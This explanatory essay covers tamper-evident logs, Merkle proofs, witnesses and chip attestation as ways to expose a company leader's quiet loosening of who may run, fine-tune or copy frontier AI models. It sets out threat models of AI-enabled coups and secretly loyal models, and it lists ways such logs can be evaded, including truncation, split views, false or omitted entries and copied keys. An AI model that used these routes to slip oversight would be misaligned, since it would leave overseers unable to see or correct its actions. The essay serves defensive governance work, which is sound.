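# Tamper-evident records and outside audits of changes to access policies at AI companies

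## What access policies at AI companies govern, and how leaders can loosen them

An AI company's access policy consists of the rules, and the settings that enforce them, for which people and programs may copy, run or alter its models. Companies write these policies mostly to guard against thieves and rogue employees, but a company's own leaders can often loosen them, and outsiders may have no way to find out. Logs that show any tampering, audits by outside firms and laws that require companies to report might make such changes easier to detect. At best, these tools would alert someone able to respond to a chief executive's order. They cannot stop the executive from giving the order, and it is unclear how often they would expose it.

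Access policies matter most before a model's release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During such a period, no outside users can notice problems, and who can use the model and for what depends almost entirely on the access policy.

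### What the policy guards

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safety behaviour with some further training (fine-tuning). Delaney and colleagues treat theft of the weights as a separate kind of harm because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control.

Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. These versions have legitimate uses. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives an example of misuse, in which an evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. An employee could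 do the same without copying anything.

Companies need to guard the training process because a change to it affects everyone who later uses the model. A saboteur could poison the training data or corrupt the code that grades the model's answers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) add in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that any fine-tuning run could in principle produce a model that ignores its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Allowing someone to fine-tune a model therefore nearly amounts to allowing them to make their own helpful-only version.

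Large blocks of computing power also belong on the list, because someone who can direct one to their own project has, in effect, a stronger model than their colleagues have. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used more computing power to answer.

Access policies also govern usage logs, which record who ran which model and what they asked it to do. Permission to use a model without being logged is itself a privilege, and permission to edit the logs is a greater one.

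Delaney and colleagues propose that companies tell regulators who is allowed to run a model, fine-tune it or handle its weights, with approximate headcounts for each tier and a separate count for access to versions with reduced safeguards. They want this in a confidential annex, since the details would help a malicious insider. The users to count also include AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the phrase "privileged access" to AI systems inside a company as well as to its staff.

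### Four layers at which a rule can change

A loosening is a change that admits more people or programs, or removes an approval, a limit or a log. It can happen at four layers, some much more visible to outsiders than others.

The most visible of these policies is a developer's published safety framework, which covers severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. For staff who use an unreleased model through an interface, the framework says only that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged", so OpenAI could stop logging those grants without contradicting that sentence.

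Executive leadership, the general counsel, the chief information security officer and several others can propose updates to the framework itself. OpenAI commits to presenting material updates to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and to publishing the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The update procedure does not require either body's consent.

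A company's internal written policy gives the details behind its published commitments. For a phrase like "multi-party approval", it specifies how many people must approve, which teams they come from, and which models the rule covers. Outsiders usually don't see this policy. A company could reduce the number of approvers for a fine-tuning run from three to two, and its published statements would still be true.

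The enforcement point is the system that grants or refuses access requests, and its configuration can drift away from the written policy. If an administrator adds a name to a group or switches off a required approval, the new setting takes effect regardless of the written policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a security incident involving the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, gives an unusually frank account of such settings. OpenAI had reduced standing privileges (access that a person or program holds all the time, needed or not) and was still improving its collection of security logs. It disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It planned to revise its Preparedness Framework, an older published policy on severe risks, at a later date. These changes all tightened the controls,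 but the settings changed within weeks, before the public text did. A loosening could also take effect before the written policy changed, and the company would have much less reason to publicize it.

The last layer is the one-off exception, which lets named people bypass the framework, the written policy and the general configuration without changing them, for a stated reason and, in principle, a stated time. *Expanding External Access* lists temporary accounts that are disabled automatically among the controls that other industries use when they let auditors in, along with least privilege (each person gets only the access the job requires) and separation of duties (no one person controls a whole process). Companies need exceptions, but most of the protection comes from the automatic expiry. If somebody extends an exception every month, it becomes the rule without any change to the policy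 documents.

### Why a leader is hard to stop

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Delaney et al., 2026) lists the controls one might expect at a leading developer, drawn largely from Anthropic's risk reports. They include limits on how fast data can leave the network, multi-party access to the most sensitive assets, hardware security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and central detection of anomalies. Anthropic claims that these controls protect against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but makes no such claim about sophisticated insiders or states. The paper quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3, one of the graded safety standards Anthropic has set for itself.

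The sophisticated insider in these documents is someone like an engineer working with a foreign intelligence service. A chief executive needs neither skill nor stealth to get around access controls. Two-person approval works because either person can refuse, but if the chief executive appointed both and can replace them, they may lose their jobs for refusing, which makes the second approval a weaker safeguard. The person who administers the enforcement point also answers to a boss. When a senior manager uses authority to get around a control that binds everyone else, it is usually called management override. Safety staff may be no better placed to prevent it. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends whether to deploy it, but the company's leadership makes the decision.

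Davidson and colleagues argue that as models grow more dangerous, companies will restrict access even among their own employees. These restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on the grounds that it would raise productivity or reduce legal liability. Employees would find that hard to block even if they wanted to. Once AI research is automated, many of the people who now need access, and who might notice misuse, would no longer be involved. A handful of leaders could then have abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else has or even knows about, and could use them to seize power. These leaders could also train later models to be secretly loyal to them.

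That argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in those fields, well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the report makes no claim about how many leaders would try. But a leader can take early steps, such as demanding unmonitored access, without superhuman AI or a plot. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power-seeker starts out wanting something much more moderate. This is a reason to care about records of small changes to access policies.

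They recommend security "robust to even the most senior insiders". A company would either not train models without guardrails or restrict access to them, requiring people to use an interface that logs and monitors use or to get several people's permission. It would review those logs in light of each user's role and duties. Separate teams would control separate stages of development, and more than one person would review the code. Independent auditors would search the models for hidden loyalties, ideally with access to the training data, the history of the code and the relevant logs. Outside auditors would also verify that what the company tells governments and other outsiders is accurate.

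A leader could remove all these safeguards, and Davidson and colleagues concede "a real risk" of this. They offer three answers. First, no single leader can remove government oversight or terms of service backed by technical enforcement. Second, safeguards that impose little burden and have good arguments behind them are harder to drop, although Davidson and colleagues admit that many of their measures could slow work down or create legal risk. Third, a leader who never meets a clear opportunity to seize power may never start thinking about it. This last answer is a guess about psychology, which seems plausible for a leader who drifts into misuse but weak for one who has already decided to seize power.

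A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, raised a different concern, that some measures against coups could make AI systems themselves more likely to take control. The commenter argued that anyone who considers that outcome ten times worse than a coup should be careful about which measures to back, and expected more audits for hidden objectives to reduce both risks. A log of changes to access rules would probably also help with both, since keeping one need not give any more people or programs access to a model.

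### Preventing, detecting and deterring

Prevention means that the enforcement point refuses the request. Detection means that somebody learns of the change after it has taken effect. Deterrence means that the person about to order the change holds back because they expect detection and consequences. Detection is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is quick, because nobody can recall copied weights, but it works better when the harm takes months of use. This kind of deterrence requires a credible prospect of detection, because a leader who is sure that nobody will read the log has little to fear from it.

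Several detection tools come from cryptography and accounting. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, called the file's hash, so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria. An attestation is an independent party's formal statement on whether a company's claim is true.

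Auditors can be employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal auditors who independently evaluate a company's governance and controls and report directly to "the management body or board". It matters a good deal which of the two receives the report when the chief executive gave the order being audited.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a company hash a model's weights right after training, store the hash in several safe places and check regularly that the weights still match it. This check would reveal that somebody had altered the model, but not that somebody had changed who may run it, since that leaves the weights the same. To catch that kind of change, the company has to record changes to the access rules themselves.

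### A temporary testing exception

At a hypothetical company, staff make 400 changes to privileged access in a year. People switch teams, contractors need accounts, and an engineer has to reach a broken machine at night. One day the chief executive tells the head of security that three named people may run the newest model without its safeguards and without a second approver. An administrator changes the settings that afternoon and files the change as a temporary testing exception.

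This loosens the policy by admitting three people and removing an approval. The label is partly plausible, because companies do test models with the safeguards off. The published framework and the written policy have not changed. Only the settings at the enforcement point and one ticket differ from the week before, and the ticket resembles many others. The headcounts that Delaney and colleagues propose would rise by three for versions with reduced safeguards, but they ask for approximate counts, so the increase might not show. A headcount also would not show that the second approval had been removed.

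The chief executive may even have a decent reason for the order. For example, a rival's model may have just shown an alarming ability, and she wants three people she trusts to check her own company's model overnight. A log entry lets someone entitled to question her see the order, though it cannot settle whether she was right.

For the order to come to light and have consequences, five conditions must hold:

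1. Recorded: the enforcement point writes an entry when the setting changes, and nobody can later edit or delete that entry unnoticed.
2. Complete: no route to the model bypasses the log, so the lack of an entry means that no change took place.
3. Checked: someone outside the chief executive's control reads the entry and sees that a "temporary testing exception" has removed an approver.
4. Reported: that person tells someone beyond the company's management.
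5. Acted on: whoever hears of it has the power to reverse the change or penalise it, and uses that power.

If any of the five conditions fails, the order stays hidden or has no consequences. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Cryptography can help a lot with recording and less with completeness. The rest depends on people, some of whom owe their positions to the chief executive, and on boards that may face a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

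## How an append-only log exposes altered records

A company can meet the recording condition by keeping an append-only log. The company can add entries, but nobody can change or remove an old one without causing a mismatch that others can detect. Cryptographers have known for decades how to build such logs. All the methods depend on someone outside the company holding a small piece of information that the chief executive can't alter.

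### What an entry has to hold

At the hypothetical company, the chief executive's order left behind a ticket labelled "temporary testing exception", which tells an auditor very little. A useful entry would look more like this:

| Field | The chief executive's exception |
|---|---|
| Asked for by | the chief executive |
| Approved by | the head of security |
| Carried out by | an administrator, with the date and time |
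| Rule before | running the newest model without its safeguards takes two approvers |
| Rule after | three named people may do so without a second approver |
| Scope | the newest model; three accounts |
| Expiry | none |
| Reason | "temporary testing exception" |

The blank expiry date should worry an auditor about as much as the lost record of who approved the exception, because the exception will last until someone remembers to remove it.

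*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions whose entries have similar fields, including the version of the policy in force, the approver's identity and the prompt the approver saw. The paper recommends that the approver digitally sign the specific action, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log can falsely name the head of security as the approver.

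Each log entry should give the exact settings before and after the change, or a hash of them, because a summary can mislead. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) takes this approach in a prototype that logs the decisions of an automated policy checker. The prototype computes each policy's identifier from the same source text that it runs, so nobody can attach a harmless rule's name to a different rule. Hashing the settings also helps expose unlogged access changes, because the settings after one logged change should match the settings before the next. If they don't match, somebody changed something in between.

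### Hash chains

The simplest way to protect these entries is to make each one depend on all the earlier ones. Write H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain value for entry 6 is then

h₆ = H(h₅ || entry 6)

and h₅ depends in the same way on entry 5 and h₄, and so on back to the start. Rewriting entry 6 changes h₆, which changes h₇ and h₈. A checker who recomputes the chain will find that the stored values no longer fit.

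*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a log of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 random trials, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani says, this confirms that the software works as designed, since detection follows from the log's construction. The check doesn't detect a change if someone who controls the storage then recomputes every later value. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

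If someone deletes the last entry in the chain, the shorter chain is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten but missed them at the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. When the administrator makes an exception, it is the final entry until something else is logged, so the chain alone would not reveal its deletion during that time.

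Both weaknesses go away if an outsider has already stored the latest chain value. Anyone who holds h₈ can tell whether a chain the company produces later contains the same first eight entries. But to check a single entry against h₈, the outsider also needs every entry after it, and an AI company may not want to hand those over.

### Keys that change after every entry

Another approach tries to protect old entries even on a machine that an attacker has taken over. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described such a scheme in 1999, and Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied the property it provides, which they called forward integrity. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example, a logging system for Linux called Nitro.

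Such systems attach a tag to each entry, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. In simplified form, they work like this:

1. The auditor creates a secret key K₁, puts it on the logging machine and keeps a copy.
2. The machine tags entry 1 with K₁, puts K₁ through a one-way function to get K₂, and overwrites K₁.
3. It tags entry 2 with K₂, replaces K₂ with K₃, and so on.

An attacker who takes over after entry 6 finds only K₇, the key for entry 7. She can forge entry 7 and everything after it, but she can't compute K₆ from K₇, so she can't produce a valid tag for a rewritten entry 6. The auditor can derive every key from K₁ and check all the tags.

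An attacker can still cut off the end of a log undetected if the system's designers are careless. Zhao and colleagues show that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete the latest entries, restore an older tag and pass the check every time. Nitro keeps one running tag that covers all entries and encrypts the copies it writes to disk. When Zhao and colleagues replayed two known attacks 20 times each, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact.

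This kind of protection works better against a hacker than against a chief executive. Nitro relies on a short gap between the hacker's first suspicious action and the moment the hacker gains full control, during which the machine tags the incriminating entry and discards the key. A chief executive has her authority from the start and could have someone copy the current key before the administrator changes the settings. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following Schneier and Kelsey, describe the same limit. After a full takeover, the system can protect old entries but can't guarantee that new ones are genuine. Forward-secure logging would therefore protect the entries made before the key was copied, but it might not protect the most important one, which records the change to the settings.

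K₁ lets the auditor compute every tag, so the auditor can also forge them. If the company claims that the auditor invented entry 6, a judge can't settle the dispute from the tags alone. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the auditor never holds the signing key.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the right site. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and the logs let others notice when an authority issues one that it shouldn't have. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. It formally replaces RFC 6962, from 2013, which browsers still use. The tree works the same way in both versions.

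A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one is left. There are two rules:

leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from internal nodes. Without them, someone could join two hashes from inside the tree and pass the result off as a log entry.

Suppose the log has eight entries and entry 6 is the chief executive's exception. L6 is the hash of entry 6, N56 combines L5 and L6, and so on up to the root:

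```
                     root
               /              \
          N1234                N5678
         /     \              /     \
      N12       N34        N56       N78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

The company signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed value, called the log head, takes up very little space but commits the company to the content of all eight entries.

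**Proving that an entry is in the log.** The company gives the auditor entry 6 and three hashes: L5, N78 and N1234. The auditor computes

1. L6 = H(0x00 || entry 6)
2. N56 = H(0x01 || L5 || L6)
3. N5678 = H(0x01 || N56 || N78)
4. root = H(0x01 || N1234 || N5678)

and compares the result with the signed head. If they match, entry 6 is in the log. The auditor has not read any of the other seven entries.

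If somebody later changes entry 6 to name one person instead of three, the four values that the auditor computed (L6, N56, N5678 and the root) all change, while the other eleven hashes in the tree stay the same. To keep the old root, the company would have to find a different entry with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

An auditor who has saved an earlier head can check that the log has only grown. If the auditor saved a head when the log had six entries, just after the exception, its root was H(0x01 || N1234 || N56). Once the log has eight entries, the company sends the new head and three hashes, N56, N78 and N1234. The auditor first combines N1234 with N56, which must give the old root, and then combines N56 with N78, and N1234 with the result, which must give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both versions, because both calculations use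 N1234 and N56. If the company has rewritten entry 6, N56 has changed, and neither its old value nor its new one can produce both roots.

These proofs grow slowly because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. In a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. In a log of the 400 changes the hypothetical company makes in a year, an inclusion proof would need nine hashes.

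The log protects an entry only once someone outside the company has a head that covers it. If the auditor's last saved head covered five entries, the company could replace entry 6 without the auditor knowing. The company should send out heads often, ideally after every change, and also on a fixed schedule so that a missing head stands out. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an operator could deliberately delay publication, and that someone has to be watching to notice.

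An auditor also has to know about an entry before asking for proof that the log contains it. To find an exception that nobody mentioned, a monitor has to read all the entries and look for ones that shouldn't be there. Without a monitor, an exception can go unnoticed for years, even in a log that nobody has altered.

### Different versions for different readers

A company could show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, entry 6 could be the exception in the log shown to its security team, but the renewal of a contractor's account in the log shown to the auditor. The company signs heads for both logs and adds new entries to both, so each reader gets valid proofs and sees a log that only grows. Laurie and colleagues say that their auditing methods don't catch this, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

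A reader can expose a split view only by comparing heads with another reader. If the auditor and the security team both hold signed heads for eight entries and the roots differ, the signatures prove that the company signed two conflicting histories. *Fortress* (2026) describes the usual ways to arrange such comparisons. The log's operator can publish its heads on a trusted bulletin board that everyone can read, or the readers can pass heads among themselves, which is known as gossip. The paper asks whether users could instead compare heads through existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app, without a third party. An access log at an AI company would have few readers, and they may have no reason to talk to each other. The auditor might not even know that the security team has a copy.

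Comparing heads through gossip can't reveal that a log accepted a certificate but left it out, because every reader may see the same log with the same entry missing. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to check whether Certificate Transparency always identifies whoever caused a violation. They found that the basic system does so only if the log is honest, and that adding gossip doesn't remove that assumption. A scheme that Google runs for Chrome users who opt in does remove it. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt promising to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours. Chrome sends a sample of these receipts to Google, which checks that the logs added the certificates as promised.

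Receipts would also be useful for access changes. If the administrator gets a signed receipt for the exception and passes it to someone outside the company, the company can't quietly leave the entry out of the log. This works only if the administrator submits the entry and is willing to pass on the receipt.

Witnesses are probably the most practical remedy for split views. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last head it saw, asks for a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new head only if the proof holds. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies these ideas to tests of computer hardware, explains that a Merkle root alone doesn't prevent split views, but that a reader who insists on a witness's signature is safe unless the witnesses collude. A witness needs only heads and proofs, so it doesn't have to read the company's entries.

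The number of witnesses who would have to collude depends on how many signatures readers require. If there are n witnesses and readers accept a head only when k of them have signed it, two conflicting heads need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness can be enough. Requiring four signatures raises that to three. Requiring only two would give no protection, since two separate pairs of honest witnesses could each sign a different version without knowing it. However, if four signatures are required, readers stop accepting new heads whenever two witnesses are offline.

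### Keeping keys and copies out of reach

Witnesses help only if the chief executive can't give them orders. Five servers in the company's own data centres, run by people who report to her, count as one witness because she can give orders to all of them. The people who hold the signing keys must also be outside her control. If the only signature on a head is the company's, she can have someone sign a new history, and an auditor who never saved an old head has nothing to compare it with.

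The auditor also needs an independent way to learn which keys are genuine. Beshane's verifier never accepts a key just because it arrived with the signature. If it did, a company could generate a new key, sign a false log with it and send the auditor both. The prototype still offers no protection against someone who replaces the software, the keys, the logs and the verifier's settings all at once. A chief executive could order all of that at her own company, so the verifier has to run outside it.

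An outside party should hold a copy of the log's entries, encrypted if necessary, because a head can prove that content has changed but can't restore it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the stored entries are gone and no copy exists elsewhere, the published hashes show only that a log existed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Nitro, which can't stop an attacker from wiping the disk. If a chief executive deletes every copy of the log, the auditor will have reason to suspect her but may never learn who the three people were. Restoring the log from an old backup is harder to detect because the older log is internally valid. An auditor who holds a newer head will notice that entries are missing, but can't tell what they contained.

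### Proving that an entry exists without showing it

AI companies have good reasons not to publish their access logs, which name people a foreign intelligence service might want to recruit and show which controls are weakest. A commitment lets a company publish something about an entry now and reveal the entry later, or only to certain people.

The company picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes

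commitment = H(salt || entry)

The company logs a commitment, which is a hash of the entry combined with a random salt, in place of the entry itself. When an auditor is entitled to see the entry, the company hands over the entry and the salt, and the auditor checks that they produce the logged commitment. The company can't substitute a milder entry, because it would have to find a different text with the same hash. Outsiders who see only the commitment learn nothing useful about the entry's content.

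The salt is necessary because access changes are easy to guess. Beshane warns that plain hashes don't keep predictable fields confidential. If a company has 2,000 employees and 50 standard kinds of change, there are about 36.5 million possible entries in a year, each combining one name, one date and one kind of change. An ordinary computer could hash them all within a minute and see which one matches the logged hash. An inclusion proof can leak information the same way. The proof for entry 6 contains L5, so without salts, an auditor entitled to see only entry 6 could test guesses about entry 5.

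Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a system around commitments for a similar problem in the United States (*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, 2018). Judges issue orders that let law enforcement agencies obtain people's data from technology companies, and they often seal the orders so suspects don't find out. Many seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget about them, and the orders stay secret indefinitely. Frankle and colleagues propose that judges, agencies and companies post commitments to a public append-only ledger, so the public can see that an order exists without seeing its contents. A court can also post the date the seal expires, so people know when to ask for the document.

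An AI company could do the same with exceptions, publishing a commitment and an expiry date for each. Outsiders wouldn't know who received access or to what, but they could ask about an exception once its date had passed and see if the company kept issuing new ones. The number and timing of entries would still reveal a little information, for example if many appeared shortly before a release.

Frankle and colleagues also use zero-knowledge arguments, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their system, an agency can show that its request to a company follows from a judge's order without revealing either document. A company might similarly prove that two different people from an approved list had signed a change, without naming them. A change made under the chief executive's exception would fail this test because it has no second approver.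 Frankle and colleagues built their system and timed it at the scale of the roughly 900 federal judges, so performance shouldn't be an obstacle for a few hundred access changes a year, though getting a company to agree to it seems much harder.

Someone also has to keep the salts safe, because if the company destroys the salt for entry 6, nobody can check what the entry said. An entry that the company can't open is itself a reason for questions, but it is safer to give the auditor the entry and salt straight away, or to leave an encrypted copy with a third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can open three entries out of a thousand for an investigator and keep the rest closed. But they derive these keys from one key per batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

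### What logging costs

Logging access changes this way takes negligible computing time. Nakrani's hash chain takes about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second) per entry, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, which adds Merkle trees and outside publication, takes about 48 microseconds for a typical entry and stores 512 bytes.

Waiting for the disk adds the larger delay. A log can confirm an entry that is still only in memory, but a crash before the entry reaches the disk erases it. In Beshane's main test, a signed entry took a median of 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk and 16 milliseconds with the wait, and the number of entries per second fell from about 27,000 to about 240. At 400 changes a year, the slower method would add a bit over six seconds a year, so there is no good reason to use the faster one.

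Publishing the heads is cheap too. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They estimate that publishing 1,000 heads costs $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For a company that makes 400 changes a year and publishes a head after each, that would be about $1 a year on the cheaper network and $2,750 on Ethereum. These figures depend on fees, which fluctuate. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone neutral. A company and its auditor could agree on a few witnesses instead of using a blockchain.

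Usage logs are much more demanding because they may record everything a program does. Zhao and colleagues measured systems that log individual requests from programs to the operating system. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, increased processor time by 16% to 895%. In seven stress tests, it also lost 31% to 98% of the entries because it couldn't keep up. Nitro, a later system, lost at most about 2% in those tests and had 10 to 25 times less overhead. In more ordinary workloads, such as web browsing, it had 2 to 10 times less overhead.

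Nitro's own developers reported these results, and a company's ordinary load would be lighter than a stress test. Still, dropping entries under load leaves gaps in the record just as deleting them does, and an insider who knew about the problem could try to overload the logger at a convenient moment. Retrofitting an existing logger may not help. When Zhao and colleagues added their cryptography to eAudit, a fast conventional system, its overhead rose nearly sixfold and its losses about 35-fold.

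### False and missing entries

An append-only log can still contain false entries. Frankle and colleagues state that technology alone can't ensure that a log corresponds to real events, and Nakrani's guarantees assume that people record events honestly. The administrator could log the chief executive's exception as a routine renewal of three contractors' accounts. Every hash would be correct, the witnesses would sign the head, and the auditor would receive a valid proof for the false entry. But the log would preserve that entry under the administrator's signature, and nobody could change it unnoticed once people started asking questions, which might make some administrators reluctant to write it.

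Leaving the exception out of the log is even easier. If the administrator had changed the settings directly and written nothing, the company's log would have seven entries instead of eight, and every proof about those seven would still pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that their system does not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in it. Comparing the settings before and after each change might reveal the omission, but only if the next entry reports the real settings and the administrator has not restored the old ones first.

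## Making sure every change reaches the log

The administrator at the hypothetical company could leave the chief executive's exception out of the log because the enforcement point applied whatever settings it found without checking the log. A company can instead build the enforcement point to reject any access policy that comes without proof that it was logged. The administrator could still type in the three names, but the system would keep applying the old rule until somebody logged the new one.

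Browsers already treat website certificates this way. Chrome and Safari, for example, reject a newly issued public certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from certificate logs. A certificate authority could skip the logs, but visitors to its customers' websites would see a warning instead of the page. So if an authority issues a certificate it shouldn't have, either there is a public record of the certificate or it won't work in those browsers.

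A browser may accept a certificate some hours before anyone can find it in the log, because a receipt is only a promise to log the certificate. An AI company with 400 access changes a year can have its enforcement point wait for proof that each entry is in the log before applying the change.

The browser rule also works because browser makers don't answer to certificate authorities and can stop trusting one that misbehaves. An AI company's enforcement point belongs to the company, and the people who run it report to the chief executive. Outsiders therefore need a way to check what software the enforcement point is running.

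### How a chip reports what it is running

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. It usually comes with confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud among the services that offer it.

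Suppose that a server needs the key to a model's encrypted weights, and a separate key service decides whether to hand it over. The exchange, which follows the outline in documentation from the vendor Prem, would go roughly like this:

1. As the server starts, its chip hashes the software that it is about to run. The result, called a measurement, works as the software's fingerprint.
2. The key service sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
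3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the machine's security settings and the random number.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement matches approved software, and that the random number is the one it just sent. A replayed report would contain an old number.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key so that only the attested software on that server can open it, and sends it over.

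Prem describes the outcome as "mathematical proof — not a promise", which overstates it a little. The mathematics covers the signature and the hashes, but the guarantee also depends on the chip maker keeping its signing keys safe and on nobody having tampered with the chip.

A matching measurement shows only that the software is the same software somebody approved, not that it behaves well. An auditor who has read the source code also needs to know that this code produces the program on the server. The easiest way to check is to compile the code again and compare the measurements. This works only if the developer has made the build reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same program. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Intel makes builds reproducible for the software modules behind one of its confidential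 computing systems, but finds that the quality of such openness varies widely between vendors.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined hardware attestation with a public log on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac to handle alone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all the software on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log can read it. If an Apple employee put unlogged software on a server, users' devices would not send it any requests.

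Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to get into a running server. The server has no remote shell, which would let staff type commands on it from another machine, and nobody can load additional software while it is running. These restrictions apply even during an outage. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the source code the company has released, which includes the program that builds the attestations on the server and the one that checks them on the device.

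Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Until then, researchers may know that a new release exists without being able to examine it.

A chip also cannot provide evidence of what happened to it on the way to the data centre. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and a third-party observer monitors the later checks. Apple has also commissioned an outside examination of the controls on the system that puts these servers into service.

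Independent researchers have tested some of Apple's claims. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that the devices use the published protocol. The researchers could not fully compare the published code with the running programs, because Apple has released only part of the source and its builds are not reproducible.

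Dittmar and colleagues then tested the servers from outside. A device has to show a signed token that proves it may use the service, and Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature. When the researchers replaced the signature with zeros, the server still processed the request, and they concluded that the check does not seem to be active. In another test, the servers accepted tokens copied from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have caught the mismatch. An outsider would still have needed a valid one-time token to get in, but an auditor who had only read the code would have been wrong about what the servers enforce.

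An AI company could easily have the same problem. Its enforcement software might contain a rule requiring two approvers and a setting that turns the rule off. The measurement or the logged policy has to cover such settings. Otherwise, the chief executive's exception could take effect while the chip correctly reported that it was running approved software.

In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so trust doesn't depend on a single chip maker. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so it's worth asking which ones are working now.

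The first release of Google's own comparable service, Private AI Compute, relied on an outside auditor's validation of the design, and Google planned to add more attestation later. An audit like that can find design flaws that a chip's attestation wouldn't reveal, but it doesn't check the software again each time a user connects.

Apple also controls both the devices and the servers in its system. The devices trust only server software that Apple has approved, so Apple's leaders could approve a worse version and log it. Users are protected because researchers could find that version in the log. Apple's leaders could instead weaken the check on the devices, but they would have to ship that change to phones and computers that researchers own and can take apart. Outside researchers have no similar way to inspect an AI company's key service, so the design has to include outsiders from the start.

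### From the order to the key

At the hypothetical company, the newest model's weights would be stored encrypted, and only the key service could release the key. It would give a server the key only if the server's chip attested that the server was running approved software that enforced a particular access policy, and only if that policy came with an outside witness's signature on the log head and proof that the policy was in the log.

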